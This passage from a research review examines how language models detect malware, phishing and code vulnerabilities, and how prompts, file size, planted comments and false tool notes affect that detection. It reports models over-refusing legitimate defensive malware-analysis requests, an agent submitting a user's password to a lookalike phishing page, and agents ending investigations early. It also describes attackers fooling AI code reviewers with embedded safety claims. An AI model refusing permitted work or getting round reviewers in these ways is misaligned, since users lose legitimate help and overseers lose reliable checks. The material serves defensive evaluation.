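However, $d'$ is less reliable at extreme rates, because $z$ is steep near 0% and 100% and a handful of samples can change it a lot. With the direct prompt, Opus 4.8 missed about ten of roughly 5,000 vulnerable samples (0.2%), which gives a $d'$ of 1.16. Five misses would have given 1.37, and twenty would have given 0.94. Chance alone could produce most of that range, and so could a few wrong labels, so the real gain could be much smaller or larger than the measured one, from 1.16 to 1.43. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large had miss rates that round to 0.0%, and the formula gives infinity for a recall of exactly 100%.

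With the proof-of-exploit prompt, $J$ rose for all twelve models. Among the ten where $d'$ can be calculated under both prompts, $d'$ rose for five, fell for four and stayed the same for Claude Sonnet 5, with an average change of about 0.01. If the prompt improved discrimination in general, $d'$ should have risen for most of the ten.

Even the individual changes in $d'$ may not be changes in discrimination, because unequal spreads like those Cacioli found can make $d'$ change with the threshold. Recall and the false positive rate fell together for every model in AWS's test, and whenever both fall, a higher threshold alone can explain the change under some pair of distributions with unequal spreads. There may still be a real effect on discrimination in some models, but the data can be explained without one.

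A higher threshold can still be useful to someone who wants fewer alarms and can accept more misses. With the proof-of-exploit prompt, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 60% to 78%, but this increase doesn't show that the model became better at understanding code.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar result for refusals. It uses the same two formulas, counting a refused unsafe request as a hit and a refused safe one as a false alarm. It finds that system prompts change how readily models refuse more than how well they distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones. It includes a baseline without a system prompt for some of the models, which neither AWS nor Shahriar and colleagues have, but deciding whether to help a user is a different task from judging a package.

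*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) comes closer because it varies the system prompt in a phishing detection test. In a small experiment on two Gemini models, the researchers changed the system prompt and the user's prompt independently, and the system prompt mattered much more. The same instruction raised the false positive rate by 2.6 percentage points in one model and by 65 in another, so a developer who tests a prompt on one model and then switches to another can't assume that the threshold for flagging phishing will stay the same. More specific instructions didn't always help.

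Still, some of their prompts did very well. The best reached 93.7% recall at a 3.8% false positive rate ($d'$ = 3.3), and the gains carried over to other models without changes to the prompt. This is a reason to doubt that a security instruction always just shifts the model's threshold for reporting a threat. A prompt can also tell a model which evidence to look at, which could plausibly improve discrimination when that evidence is in the input and the model would otherwise ignore it.

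### A model that is busy with something else

All of these tests already require the model to give a verdict. An agent doing another job might not check for threats at all, so a security instruction could help by making it check.

In February 2026, 1Password, which sells a password manager, tested models with a benchmark called SCAM (Security Comprehension and Awareness Measure). *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes 30 workplace scenarios in which a model gets simulated email, web browsing, form filling and a password vault. A simulated user makes ordinary requests, such as opening a colleague's document, and the work contains a trap. Nobody tells the model to look for threats. In Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials*, Meller says that most benchmarks test whether someone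 can trick a model into breaking its rules, while SCAM tests whether models "walk into attacks on their own".

Eight models each went through every scenario three times without special instructions and three times with a "security skill", a document of about 1,200 words on how to think about threats. A model scored highest if it warned the user and refused the dangerous action, and lowest if it carried out the action without noticing anything wrong.

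| Model | Safety score without the document | Safety score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.6% | 99.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.5% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.9% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.9% | 94.8% |

With the document, critical failures, such as typing a password into a fake login page, fell from 287 to 10 across all models and runs. (Meller's introduction gives 65 and 2 for six models, with no explanation of the difference.) Without the document, every model committed at least one critical failure in every run.

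In one scenario, the user asks the agent to open a shared document. The link goes to acmecorp-sharepoint.com-docs.cloud, which looks like the company's own site but belongs to whoever controls com-docs.cloud. Without the security document, Claude Opus 4.6 opened the link, fetched the user's real password from the vault and submitted it. It told the user that the address was a lookalike and possibly a phishing page only after submitting the password. The security document tells models to read a domain from right to left before opening a link. With it, Opus 4.6 warned about the link while it was still summarizing the inbox.

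A lower threshold alone doesn't explain this very well. Opus 4.6 readily recognized the fake domain once it examined the address, and with the instruction it did so before clicking. In another scenario, the user asks the agent to forward meeting notes that contain database passwords. Without the security document, which includes an instruction to read content before sharing it, every model forwarded the notes on every run. With the document, six of the eight models refused every time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still failed on all three runs and GPT-4.1 Mini failed on one.

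These effects are big and probably real, but SCAM doesn't measure false alarms. Meller reports no scenarios in which the link, the shop or the contractor was genuine. An agent that warned about every link and refused to forward anything would score close to 100%, even though it would be too annoying to keep using. A jump from 35% to 95% could come from better judgment or from general suspicion, and the published scores don't show which.

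1Password wrote both the document and the test. Meller says that the document doesn't mention any of the scenarios, but its advice on reading domains and checking content before sharing fits two of them exactly. The comparison also lacks a control document, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement a single sentence telling the model to be careful would have achieved.

An earlier study, *The Information Security Awareness of Large Language Models* (Cohen, Agmon and colleagues, 2024), did include something like that control. It used 30 questions in which a user unknowingly asks for help with something unsafe, such as stopping the notifications that tell them to change an old password. ChatGPT gave sound advice when asked directly whether to update passwords, but when asked how to stop the notifications, it explained how to turn them off.

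A later extension of the study tested 30 newer models under three system prompts: the model's default prompt if it had one, "You are a helpful assistant", and the same sentence followed by a short security instruction. The instruction said that users know little about information security and included the sentence "Do not give them advice that endangers them." Three language models scored each answer on a scale from 1 (unsafe help without a warning) to 3 (a refusal with a warning).

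The security instruction raised the average score by 0.60 over the default prompt and by 0.54 over the generic one. The difference between the default and generic prompts was too small to distinguish from chance. The content of the added words therefore mattered, not just the presence of a system prompt, and very few words had a clear effect. Cohen and colleagues had adjusted their questions until three pilot models gave a mix of good and bad answers, so scores had plenty of room to improve. Ordinary questions might show a smaller gain.

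The test has the same gap as SCAM. Every question contains an unsafe request, so a model that became wary of everything would also have improved its score. The models also only gave advice and had no tools, so the result doesn't show whether one added sentence would stop an agent already halfway through installing a package.

### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies tested a frontier model on the same malicious and safe packages, skills or web pages with and without a security-focused system prompt, asked for the same verdict each time, and reported both false-positive and false-negative rates. The phishing study comes closest, but it covers a different kind of threat. For an agent with another job to do, the comparison would need both harmless and dangerous versions of the tasks.

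brin-bench would be a natural place to start, but it may be too small. Suppose Superagent repeated its test with a neutral prompt, and Opus 4.6 caught only 37 of the 185 flagged artifacts, or 20%, compared with 43% under the security prompt. If it also raised only one false alarm, its $d'$ would be about 1.9, close to the 2.0 it had with the security prompt. The instruction would then have done little except loosen the threshold. If it raised the same four false alarms as before, its $d'$ would be about 1.4, and the instruction would seem to have improved discrimination considerably. The two conclusions differ by three verdicts on 300 safe artifacts.

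## Why do models miss threats even when told to look?

When a model misses a threat, the test result shows only that it answered "safe" or gave no usable answer, not why. To find the cause, a tester has to change one thing in the input and test the same artifact again. The tester also has to test a safe artifact with the same change, because almost any addition to a prompt can make a model more likely to flag everything, including safe artifacts.

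### The deciding fact is outside the artifact

Suppose two login pages have identical HTML. One belongs to a bank, and the other is a copy on a domain that somebody registered yesterday. A model that receives only the HTML gets the same input twice, so it flags both pages with the same probability $q$. On pairs like this, its recall and its false positive rate are both $q$:

$$J = r - f = q - q = 0$$

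A security prompt can raise or lower $q$, but $J$ stays at zero. Looking up the registration date could immediately distinguish the two pages. Evidence outside the content was decisive for 45 of the 106 misses in Superagent's test. A C function that is safe only if its callers check their inputs poses the same problem.

A model's knowledge from training is a poor substitute for looking up current information. *MemoPhishAgent* (2026) describes a phishing detector that gives its model a search tool because phishing tactics and legitimate domains both change quickly. The detector can also open linked pages, since phishing sites often put the harmful step behind a redirect.

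Sometimes a model misses a threat because it hasn't received the harmful content. Some phishing sites show that content only to visitors who look like real victims, so *PhishParrot* (2025) uses a language model to choose browser and network settings that will make the site reveal it. Software packages can also keep harmful code out of a scan. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues give the example of a JavaScript program that downloads a file and runs its text as code. Whoever controls that file can change what the program does, even after a scan.

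To test whether the model missed the threat because it lacked information, a tester can leave the page unchanged and add one line giving the domain's age, as one day in one run and ten years in another. If the model flags the page only when the domain is a day old, it was missing that fact. If it flags the page both times, the extra line probably just made it more suspicious. For redirects and downloads, the tester would instead give the model whatever a victim's machine received.

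### A few harmful lines in a very large file

Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026), published in April, describes a test on 100 Workers scripts, small programs that Cloudflare runs on its servers for customers. Its production rules had blocked all 100 as malicious or abusive: 52 were for phishing, 35 relayed traffic as proxies, and the rest abused file hosting or streaming. Seven models, three of them "frontier", judged each script in 23 versions, most with added comments claiming that the code was safe. Cloudflare doesn't name the models or explain why it reports 18,400 calls, which is enough for eight models rather than seven.

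| Size of script | Scripts | Detected, no added comments | Detected, 20 added comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 12.3% |

Detection was close to 100% for scripts below 500 KB and between 12% and 18% for those above 3 MB, depending on the number of comments. The test included no safe scripts, so the high rates for small files could partly be due to models flagging nearly everything.

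A model can miss harmful code in a large file for two reasons. The code may fall outside the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, or the model may receive the harmful lines but overlook them among thousands of harmless ones. Cloudflare says that both happen, but its results for the largest files can't show which one caused a miss. The models' windows held between 376 KB and 2.8 MB, so Cloudflare had to cut every script over 3 MB to fit. The 13 scripts between 500 KB and 3 MB would be more informative, because some models could read some of them whole, but Cloudflare doesn't break down the results for each size by model.

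Cutting doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the model with the smallest window, 376 KB, detected 90% of the original scripts. Even if it caught all 67 scripts under 3 MB, it must also have caught about 23 of the 33 larger ones. The other models could take in more of each file, but they can't have caught more than about one in ten of the larger scripts on average. If Cloudflare always kept the start of the file, the other models received everything the first model did, plus a lot more harmless code. Dilution would explain this result, but so would the first model having a very low threshold for flagging scripts. Running the models on safe scripts of the same size would have helped settle the question.

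Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MalTotal*, counted unread samples separately from misjudged ones. They gave DeepSeek-V3, an older open model, 250 malicious code samples in five programming languages, each at three levels of detail. These counts come from the percentages they published for each language:

| What the model received | Too long to read, of 250 | Missed, of those it could read |
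|---|---|---|
| The whole repository | 63 | 9 of 187 |
| Only the files with sensitive operations | 24 | 9 of 226 |
| An excerpt that people had cut by hand | 0 | 1 of 250 |

For whole repositories, the context window was a much bigger problem than dilution. But in JavaScript, the model missed the malicious code in 7 of the 43 repositories it could read, compared with one of 50 excerpts, which looks like dilution. The people who cut the excerpts already knew where the malicious code was, so an automatic tool might not choose them as well. The experiment also had no safe samples, and an excerpt made up almost entirely of sensitive operations might look suspicious even when harmless.

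A model can also miss a threat because automatic excerpt selection leaves out the malicious code. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues found that this caused some of the misses that remained after preprocessing, where the code ranked just below the three parts sent to the model.

The clearest evidence of dilution comes from older models. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025) varied file size and the position of the flaw while keeping every file within the context window. Detection fell as files grew, and fell more steeply as the flaw moved towards the end. In the largest files, the models concentrated on the beginning.

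The same method would work for malware. A tester can take a short malicious script that the model catches and add harmless code until the file nearly fills the context window, then keep adding until it overflows. If the model starts missing the threat before the file overflows, the cause is dilution, but if it does so only once the harmful lines no longer reach it, the cause is the window's limit. The tester should also try the harmful lines in several positions and pad a safe script in the same way.

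### Claims of safety inside the file

In March 2026, Cloudflare found a Workers script with thousands of lines of notices, in several languages, telling automated reviewers that the code was harmless. Cloudflare imitated these notices in the comments it added to its 100 test scripts.

Cloudflare's main result is that detection depends on how much of the file the comments take up. Average detection was 67.3% with no added comments and 53.3% when they made up less than 1% of the file. It rose to 77.0% at 1% to 10%, and to about 98% or 99% at more than a quarter. Cloudflare concludes that a few claims can nudge a model towards "benign", while a large number exposes the attacker.

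But the scripts in these groups also differ in size. Twenty comments are a tiny share of a 3 MB file and could be a large share of a very small one, so the group below 1% must contain mostly large scripts, which models tend to miss anyway. Without the 36 scripts under 100 KB, average detection would be about 51% even with no added comments. Script size may also explain the high rates in the other groups, because only small scripts can consist largely of comments, and models already caught nearly all of the small scripts.

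Comparing the same 100 scripts with and without comments avoids this problem. Weighted by the number of scripts in each size group, average detection was about 67% with no added comments, 65% with one and 67% with 20. File size therefore probably explains most of the drop from 67.3% to 53.3%. With 1,000 comments, detection rose in five of the seven models and the average rose from 68% to 75%, so the claim that large numbers of notices backfire is better supported.

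The averages also hide differences between models. With 20 comments, the detection rate of the model with the smallest context window fell from 90% to 67%, while none of the three frontier models' rates fell. The language of the comments could also matter. At 1,000 comments, one of the cheaper models detected 68% of the scripts with English comments and 82% with Russian ones, although the code was the same.

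Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested vulnerable code instead of malicious scripts and also found that comments had little effect. He wrote 100 programs, typically of 15 to 60 lines, and prepared versions that differed only in their comments. Claude Opus 4.6 found 95 of the flaws when the code had no comments and 94 when it had comments meant to suppress a warning. Detection rates didn't change significantly for any of the eight models. Three of the models, all open, found only 53% to 72% of the flaws in code without comments, so obvious flaws alone don't explain the result.

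The test could still have missed an effect of a few points, since each model judged each version only once. Thornton counted a flaw as found if the answer contained an expected keyword, which a model could simply repeat from the comment. He checked 14 answers and found one where this had happened. He used no safe code, so the effect on false alarms is unknown. His comments were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep revising them. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites a study in which attackers repeatedly refined the text accompanying a code change and got 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities past automated reviewers.

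To check whether a claim in a file caused the model to miss a threat, a tester can replace the claim with neutral text of the same length. Deleting the claim would also shorten the file, which could make the threat easier to detect because less text surrounds it. If the model repeatedly flags the neutral version but passes the original, the claim probably caused the miss.

### False assurances from a tool

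A claim of safety may have more influence when it seems to come from the reviewer's own tools. Liu and Gao's October 2026 study tested this with static analysis. They used pairs of vulnerable and fixed C and C++ functions from PrimeVul and built an analyser that writes notes about risky operations, such as whether the code checks an index before using it. They then falsified some of the notes to say either that a vulnerable function had a check it lacked (a false assurance) or that a fixed function lacked a check it had (a false alarm). Eleven model configurations from four Chinese companies made 16,572 judgments.

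DeepSeek's flash model, with its reasoning mode off, found 75% of 83 vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. Four of seven models that Liu and Gao tested later lost 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 configurations. The DeepSeek model even cleared more of the fixed functions with false alarms, 79% compared with 67%, because the alarm prompted it to look for the check, which it found.

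Liu and Gao measure the difference as

$$A = \left[P(\text{safe} \mid \text{false assurance}) - P(\text{safe} \mid \text{true notes})\right] - \left[P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{false alarm}) - P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{true notes})\right]$$

The first bracket covers vulnerable functions and the second covers fixed ones. If models followed both kinds of false note equally, $A$ would be zero. In the seven later models, false assurances moved 11% of verdicts towards "safe", while false alarms moved 6% away from "vulnerable". This gives an average $A$ of about 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24. Liu and Gao had settled on this hypothesis and its analysis before running those models.

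An assurance probably gives a model a reason to stop looking. The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. It may also be harder to establish that a check is missing than that one exists, so Liu and Gao asked the model to verify each note in a separate call. It then refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, which suggests that it could usually spot a false assurance but often hadn't checked. Difficulty still explains some of the gap, since in 57 pairs, the model refuted every false alarm about a function in 48 cases but every false assurance in only 36.

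Changing the wording of the main prompt didn't reliably fix the problem. Presenting assurances as claims that still needed checking raised detection by 18 points on the first set of functions, but by only about 7 points on new functions, which was not statistically significant. Verifying the notes in a separate call and listing the refuted ones raised detection from 54% to 66% on a new set. For a second model, Alibaba's qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

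The result probably differs from Thornton's partly because of where the claim appears. There is less reason to trust a comment written by the person whose code is under review than a note that the prompt presents as an analyser's output. But the two studies also used different programs and mostly different models. Liu and Gao tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so their result doesn't contradict Thornton's figures for those companies' models. A direct test would present the same false claim about the same function, once as a comment and once as a tool's note.

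### Failing to understand, or understanding and not flagging

A model may answer "safe" even when it is given all the evidence and no misleading claims. It has either failed to identify what the code does, or identified it but not rated it suspicious enough to flag.

Encoding can stop a model from understanding code, even when the code fits easily in the context window. DeepSeek V4 Flash mistook an encoded file of only about 8,000 tokens for an advertising library until Noirot Ferrand and colleagues decoded it. Encoding can also cause dilution, because it makes code longer. One common tool turns a six-token program that prints "Hello World!" into 790 tokens. Harmless encoded code can also trigger false alarms, as happened with the package @kittycad/lib, which contained an encoded program. A model can therefore flag an encoded payload correctly without knowing what it does.

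Some flaws are hard to understand even in plain code. Four of the five commercial models in Thornton's test missed a login check whose running time reveals something about the secret. Three missed a race condition, in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it. Thornton thinks the models can't do the reasoning needed to find these flaws. That is plausible, but he had only one or a few examples of each flaw and didn't test the models' understanding separately.

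In a preliminary experiment, Liu and Gao found signs that a DeepSeek model understood individual lines of code but not always what they meant for security. It judged both versions of a function correctly in only 10 of 30 C and C++ pairs, yet its statements about individual lines were almost always right. Its errors were mostly omissions and bad judgments.

A threshold effect is easier to see in their main experiment. Without any notes, the DeepSeek model found 45% of the vulnerable functions with its reasoning mode off and 78% with it on. But its false positive rate also rose, from about 27% to 64%. Its $d'$, which measures how well it separated vulnerable from fixed functions, was low in both settings, at about 0.5 with reasoning off and 0.4 with it on. Many of the misses with reasoning off were therefore due to the model's threshold for flagging a function, at least in the sense that a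 setting that flagged more functions would have caught them.

A threshold can also be too high because the prompt doesn't define what counts as a threat. Cloudflare's test set included proxy scripts that relay traffic, which is abusive on its platform but has legitimate uses elsewhere. A model could describe such a script accurately and still call it benign. Cloudflare recommends asking a specific question, such as whether the script is a proxy, instead of asking whether it is abusive.

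A tester can tell these failures apart by asking the model, in separate calls, what the code does, how suspicious it is from 0 to 100, and whether it is safe. A wrong description suggests the model did not understand the code, and if the description becomes correct once the tester decodes the file, encoding was the obstacle. If the description is correct and the score is just below the level at which the model flags code, the threshold is the likely problem. If the description is correct but the score is as low as for ordinary safe code, the model has probably misjudged what the behavior means, and lowering the threshold enough to catch it would cause many false alarms.

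A model that describes the code correctly may still not have understood it when it gave the original verdict. The question may have made the model read more carefully, as happened when Liu and Gao asked for a check of each note.

### Answers without a verdict

Some apparent misses are refusals rather than judgments. A model may refuse to analyze malware because the request resembles one for help with an attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 real examples from a US college competition in which teams defend computer systems. Models refused 34.3% of the malware analysis requests, and they refused defensive requests with security-sensitive keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. These were requests for help, so models could refuse much less often when asked only for a safe-or-dangerous verdict. But the wording around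 a request can affect whether a model refuses, even when the task is the same. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which three frontier models refused a request with one preamble but complied when the preamble was different.

Models can also return an answer that the surrounding software can't read. In Cloudflare's test, two of the frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or refusals when a script contained 1,000 or more comments.

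The reported miss rate depends on how the tester scores missing verdicts. Suppose a model receives 100 malicious packages, flags 60, calls 20 safe and gives no verdict on the other 20. The miss rate is 40% if the tester counts missing verdicts as "safe" and 25% if the tester leaves them out. The 40% figure is right for a system that installs a package unless the model flags it. A system that blocks every package the model doesn't clearly call safe would let through only 20 of the 100.

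Researchers treat missing or malformed answers differently. Liu and Gao counted missing verdicts as wrong when they measured accuracy, and of the ten vulnerable functions that the DeepSeek model stopped detecting when given false assurances, two were cases where it gave no verdict. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers when it compared detection rates by comment share, so an attack that worked by making the model's answer malformed wouldn't have lowered the detection rate. Keeping the raw answers and repeating the request with a different preamble or a simpler answer format would show how many missing verdicts are refusals or formatting failures.

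## Do tools and longer investigation close the gap?

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. But the same model flagged most of the safe code in AWS's single-pass test and missed most of the vulnerable functions in ZeroPath's test.

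These results are compatible because the Firefox work was a search. The model could make many wrong guesses, since running the browser showed which ones were right.

### How the Firefox search worked

Anthropic first had its model Claude search for flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. After 20 minutes, Claude reported a use-after-free, a flaw in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. One researcher reproduced the flaw on a separate virtual machine, and two colleagues confirmed it. By the time they had filed the report, Claude had found 50 more inputs that caused crashes. In total, Claude went through nearly 6,000 C++ files, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports.

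Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* counts 22 vulnerabilities and 90 other bugs, so only about one report in five concerned a vulnerability. That would be poor precision for a malware scanner, but these reports came with small test cases that engineers could run to reproduce the problem, and Mozilla has also fixed most of the other 90 bugs.

Suppose a model has a chance $q$ of triggering a particular flaw on each attempt, and it makes $k$ independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

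$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

If each guess independently has a $q$ = 2% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of $k$ = 100 guesses is right is about 87%. On average, 98% of the guesses are wrong, but the engineers never see them if the test rejects them.

A prompt that would ruin a single-pass test can therefore work well in a search. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes its core instructions, which tell the model that a certain part of the code contains a bug and ask it to find the bug and build a test case. A model given these instructions would probably flag everything if it couldn't run the test. Mozilla's earlier experiments, in which GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 only read the code, produced too many false positives to be practical.

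AWS's proof-of-exploit prompt sounds similar, but nobody ran the exploit in AWS's single-pass test. A model that misunderstands the code can also misjudge whether its attack would work.

The number of vulnerabilities counted also depends on the proof required. Mozilla rates a bug as high-severity if it produces certain dangerous memory errors, even without a working attack. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn the bugs it had submitted into working attacks. The model succeeded in only two cases, after several hundred runs that cost about $4,000, and only with some of the browser's protections removed. If Mozilla had required a working attack, it would have rejected most of the 22 vulnerabilities.

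### No test confirms that code is safe

A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that code is safe, because the model may have tried the wrong things. Firefox still had many security bugs after Opus 4.6's February search ended. In April, Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 security bugs that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found, and rated 180 of them high-severity. Mozilla's published sample of recently fixed bugs includes one that was 15 years old and another that was 20. Some of the 271 may have been in files that Opus 4.6 never examined.

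A guard has to make this kind of judgment. When a coding agent asks whether it can install a package, the agent will install it whether the guard answers "I found nothing" or "it's safe". Running the package in a sandbox helps, as Truong-Le and colleagues found with skills. But malware can stay inactive until a certain date or until it reaches a particular victim, so a run that shows nothing suspicious is weaker evidence than a crash.

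### Backdoors in compiled programs

In BinaryAudit, a test from the company Quesma, agents have tools and time but must also decide when a program is clean. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*. They added backdoors (hidden ways for an attacker to get in) to open-source network programs, then compiled the programs into machine code, which loses most of the names and structure that make source code readable. The agents could use Ghidra and Radare2, which translate machine code back into something closer to source code.

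In most of the backdoor tasks, an agent had to give the address of the function containing the backdoor, so it could not score by calling every program malicious. In some tasks, it instead had to identify which of three programs had backdoors. The tasks also included clean programs to measure false positives.

Claude Opus 4.5 found one backdoor in a web server in five minutes. It searched the server's files for suspicious text and found nothing, then listed the system functions the files used, including `popen`, which runs shell commands. It traced the `popen` call to a function that ran any command sent in a hidden HTTP header, and checked that the server used that function. The function's name, `li_check_debug_header`, was still visible and probably helped, although Grabowski and colleagues say they gave the agents no debug symbols.

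Opus 4.6 missed a backdoor that the researchers considered embarrassingly obvious. They had changed dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses, to run any command that arrived in a certain kind of network message. The model found the right function and identified that it ran a shell command, but concluded that this was probably dnsmasq's normal way of running scripts and didn't check where the command came from. It already had the tools to check, so more tools wouldn't have helped.

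Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the test's leaderboard, covers 26 models. None found more than 49% of the backdoors:

| Model | Backdoors found | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | about 21–25% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex, xhigh | 46% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 25% |

The false positive rates for the two Claude models are calculated from their other results. Quesma's *claude-opus-4.5* lists 33 tasks, which the model attempted three times each. Nineteen involved hidden malicious code, eight used clean programs, and six only tested whether the agent could operate the tools. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 21 of 57 attempts on the malicious code tasks and raised six false alarms in 24 attempts on clean programs. Quesma's *claude-opus-4.6* gives an overall pass rate of 65% for Opus 4.6, which implies five or six false alarms.

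GPT-5.2 Codex is the most encouraging case. It found only 9% of the backdoors in its ordinary setting, but in the xhigh setting, which lets it reason for longer, it found 46% and raised no false alarms. A looser threshold alone can't explain this. But if it also had 24 attempts on clean programs, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 12%. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical malware detector needs a rate below 0.001%.

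GPT-5.4, a newer model, did much worse. It found 2% of the backdoors in its ordinary setting and 18% in the xhigh setting, so longer reasoning helped but still left it far behind. The leaderboard's results for these models don't show how Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra would do.

A correct verdict on a clean program also doesn't show that the agent investigated it properly. According to Quesma's *sozu-backdoor-detect-negative2*, GPT-5 cleared one clean program every time, in about two minutes. Across the whole test, GPT-5 found 2% of the backdoors, so it would probably have cleared most programs whether they were clean or not.

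### Attacks in a pile of log records

A company that misses a malicious program may still notice the attack in its computer logs. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, built from recordings of real attack methods. The models had to write their own queries to search the database and submit the exact times of malicious events, without being told what kind of attack to look for.

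Simbian, which employs the researchers and sells products for security operations, concluded that models fail at defense without a "sophisticated harness". SecurityBrief quotes the company's claim that its own approach is 95% accurate in customers' systems. That figure isn't a score on this benchmark, so it can't be compared with the models' results.

To pass, a model had to find at least half of the evidence for every tactic (a broad category of attacker behavior, such as collecting data). None of the 11 models in the April launch passed. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the five models the paper reports on, reaching the required level on 5 of 13 tactics. The other four didn't reach it on any.

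The paper reports that Opus 4.6 correctly flagged 3.8% of malicious events, while Jacobs, in *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks*, reports that it detected an average of 46% of the evidence per tactic, from 25% on its worst tactic to 63% on its best. These figures must measure different things, because Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* gives both a coverage score of 0.46 and 4.49% of events for the same model. If the 46% were a share of events, the model would have found at least a quarter of them, since it scored 25% on its worst tactic.

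Which figure matters depends on the job. An analyst who finds one event from an attack can often trace the rest, so missing 96% of the records may be acceptable, but missing a whole stage of the attack is more serious. The benchmark's labels are based on Sigma rules, which are fixed patterns that security software matches against logs. A program that ran the same rules would score close to 100%, so the benchmark can't show whether a model notices attacks that existing rules miss.

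Some agents stopped too early. Jacobs writes that GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often ended their investigations because they judged the task complete after finding about 2% of events. Opus 4.6 found about three times as many events as Gemini 3 Flash but cost nearly $18 per investigation, compared with 19 cents for Flash.

Agents also fail to use evidence they have already found. *APTInvestBench* (2026) tested 11 models on investigations of advanced attacks. On average, the agents collected enough evidence to establish 44.3% of the attack actions the logs could reveal, but their reports cited enough evidence for only 25.0%. Like Opus 4.6 with the dnsmasq backdoor, the agents often had the evidence they needed but didn't draw the right conclusion, or at least didn't report it.

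### Choosing where to look

An agent can miss a flaw in a large codebase because it never opens the file containing it. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that one agent session usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of a 100,000-line repository before the context window fills up.

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, has built a product to address this. Ordinary program analysis first lists the places where outside data enters the code and where it could do harm. A model then examines those places one at a time. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) compares this product with two other ways of using Claude Opus 4.8. One is a guided prompt that describes the target flaws and suggests an investigation strategy. The other is Claude Security, Anthropic's own product built around the model. The comparison also includes GPT-5.5.

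| System | Precision | Recall | Cost per real finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, guided prompt | 71.4% | 12.6% | $0.77 |
| GPT-5.5, guided prompt | 68.8% | 9.2% | $0.68 |
| Claude Security, Opus 4.8 | 63.6% | 12.2% | $72.55 |
| Semgrep Multimodal, Opus 4.8 | 69.4% | 43.5% | $0.62 |

Semgrep's product found 3.5 times as many real vulnerabilities as the guided prompt, at about the same precision. Semgrep says that models working alone can overlook up to 90% of a program's endpoints, the points where it accepts outside requests. If so, recall is low more because the models miss relevant code than because they misjudge the code they read. Claude Security had no better recall than the guided prompt and cost almost 100 times as much per finding, so adding a harness doesn't always help.

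The comparison depends heavily on how good the prompt is. Semgrep reports that its product's advantage ranged from about three to eight times across runs with Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. The advantage was seven to eight times in earlier runs, then fell to 3.5 times after Semgrep improved the prompt, which roughly doubled the models' recall. A still better prompt might reduce it further.

Semgrep's product also costs more in total. In code with 1,000 vulnerabilities, the guided prompt would find 126 for about $97, and Semgrep's product would find 435 for about $270. That $270 would pay for nearly three runs of the guided prompt, which together would find about 310 if every vulnerability were equally easy to find and the runs were independent. In practice they would probably find fewer, because they would keep finding the same easy ones. Extra spending therefore explains some of the 3.5-fold advantage,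 but probably not all.

Semgrep's own researchers determined which vulnerabilities the test code contains. If they used Semgrep's analysis tools, the list may favor flaws that the product is good at finding. The post doesn't give the number of vulnerabilities, or any results for consistency between runs, which it lists as one of the benchmark's four measures. Even with the product, more than half of the known vulnerabilities went undetected.

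Cloudflare made Semgrep's analyzer available to its agents as an optional tool, and the agents didn't use it once in a month. This doesn't contradict Semgrep's result, because Semgrep's product runs the analysis first instead of leaving the decision to the model.

### What repeated runs and second opinions add

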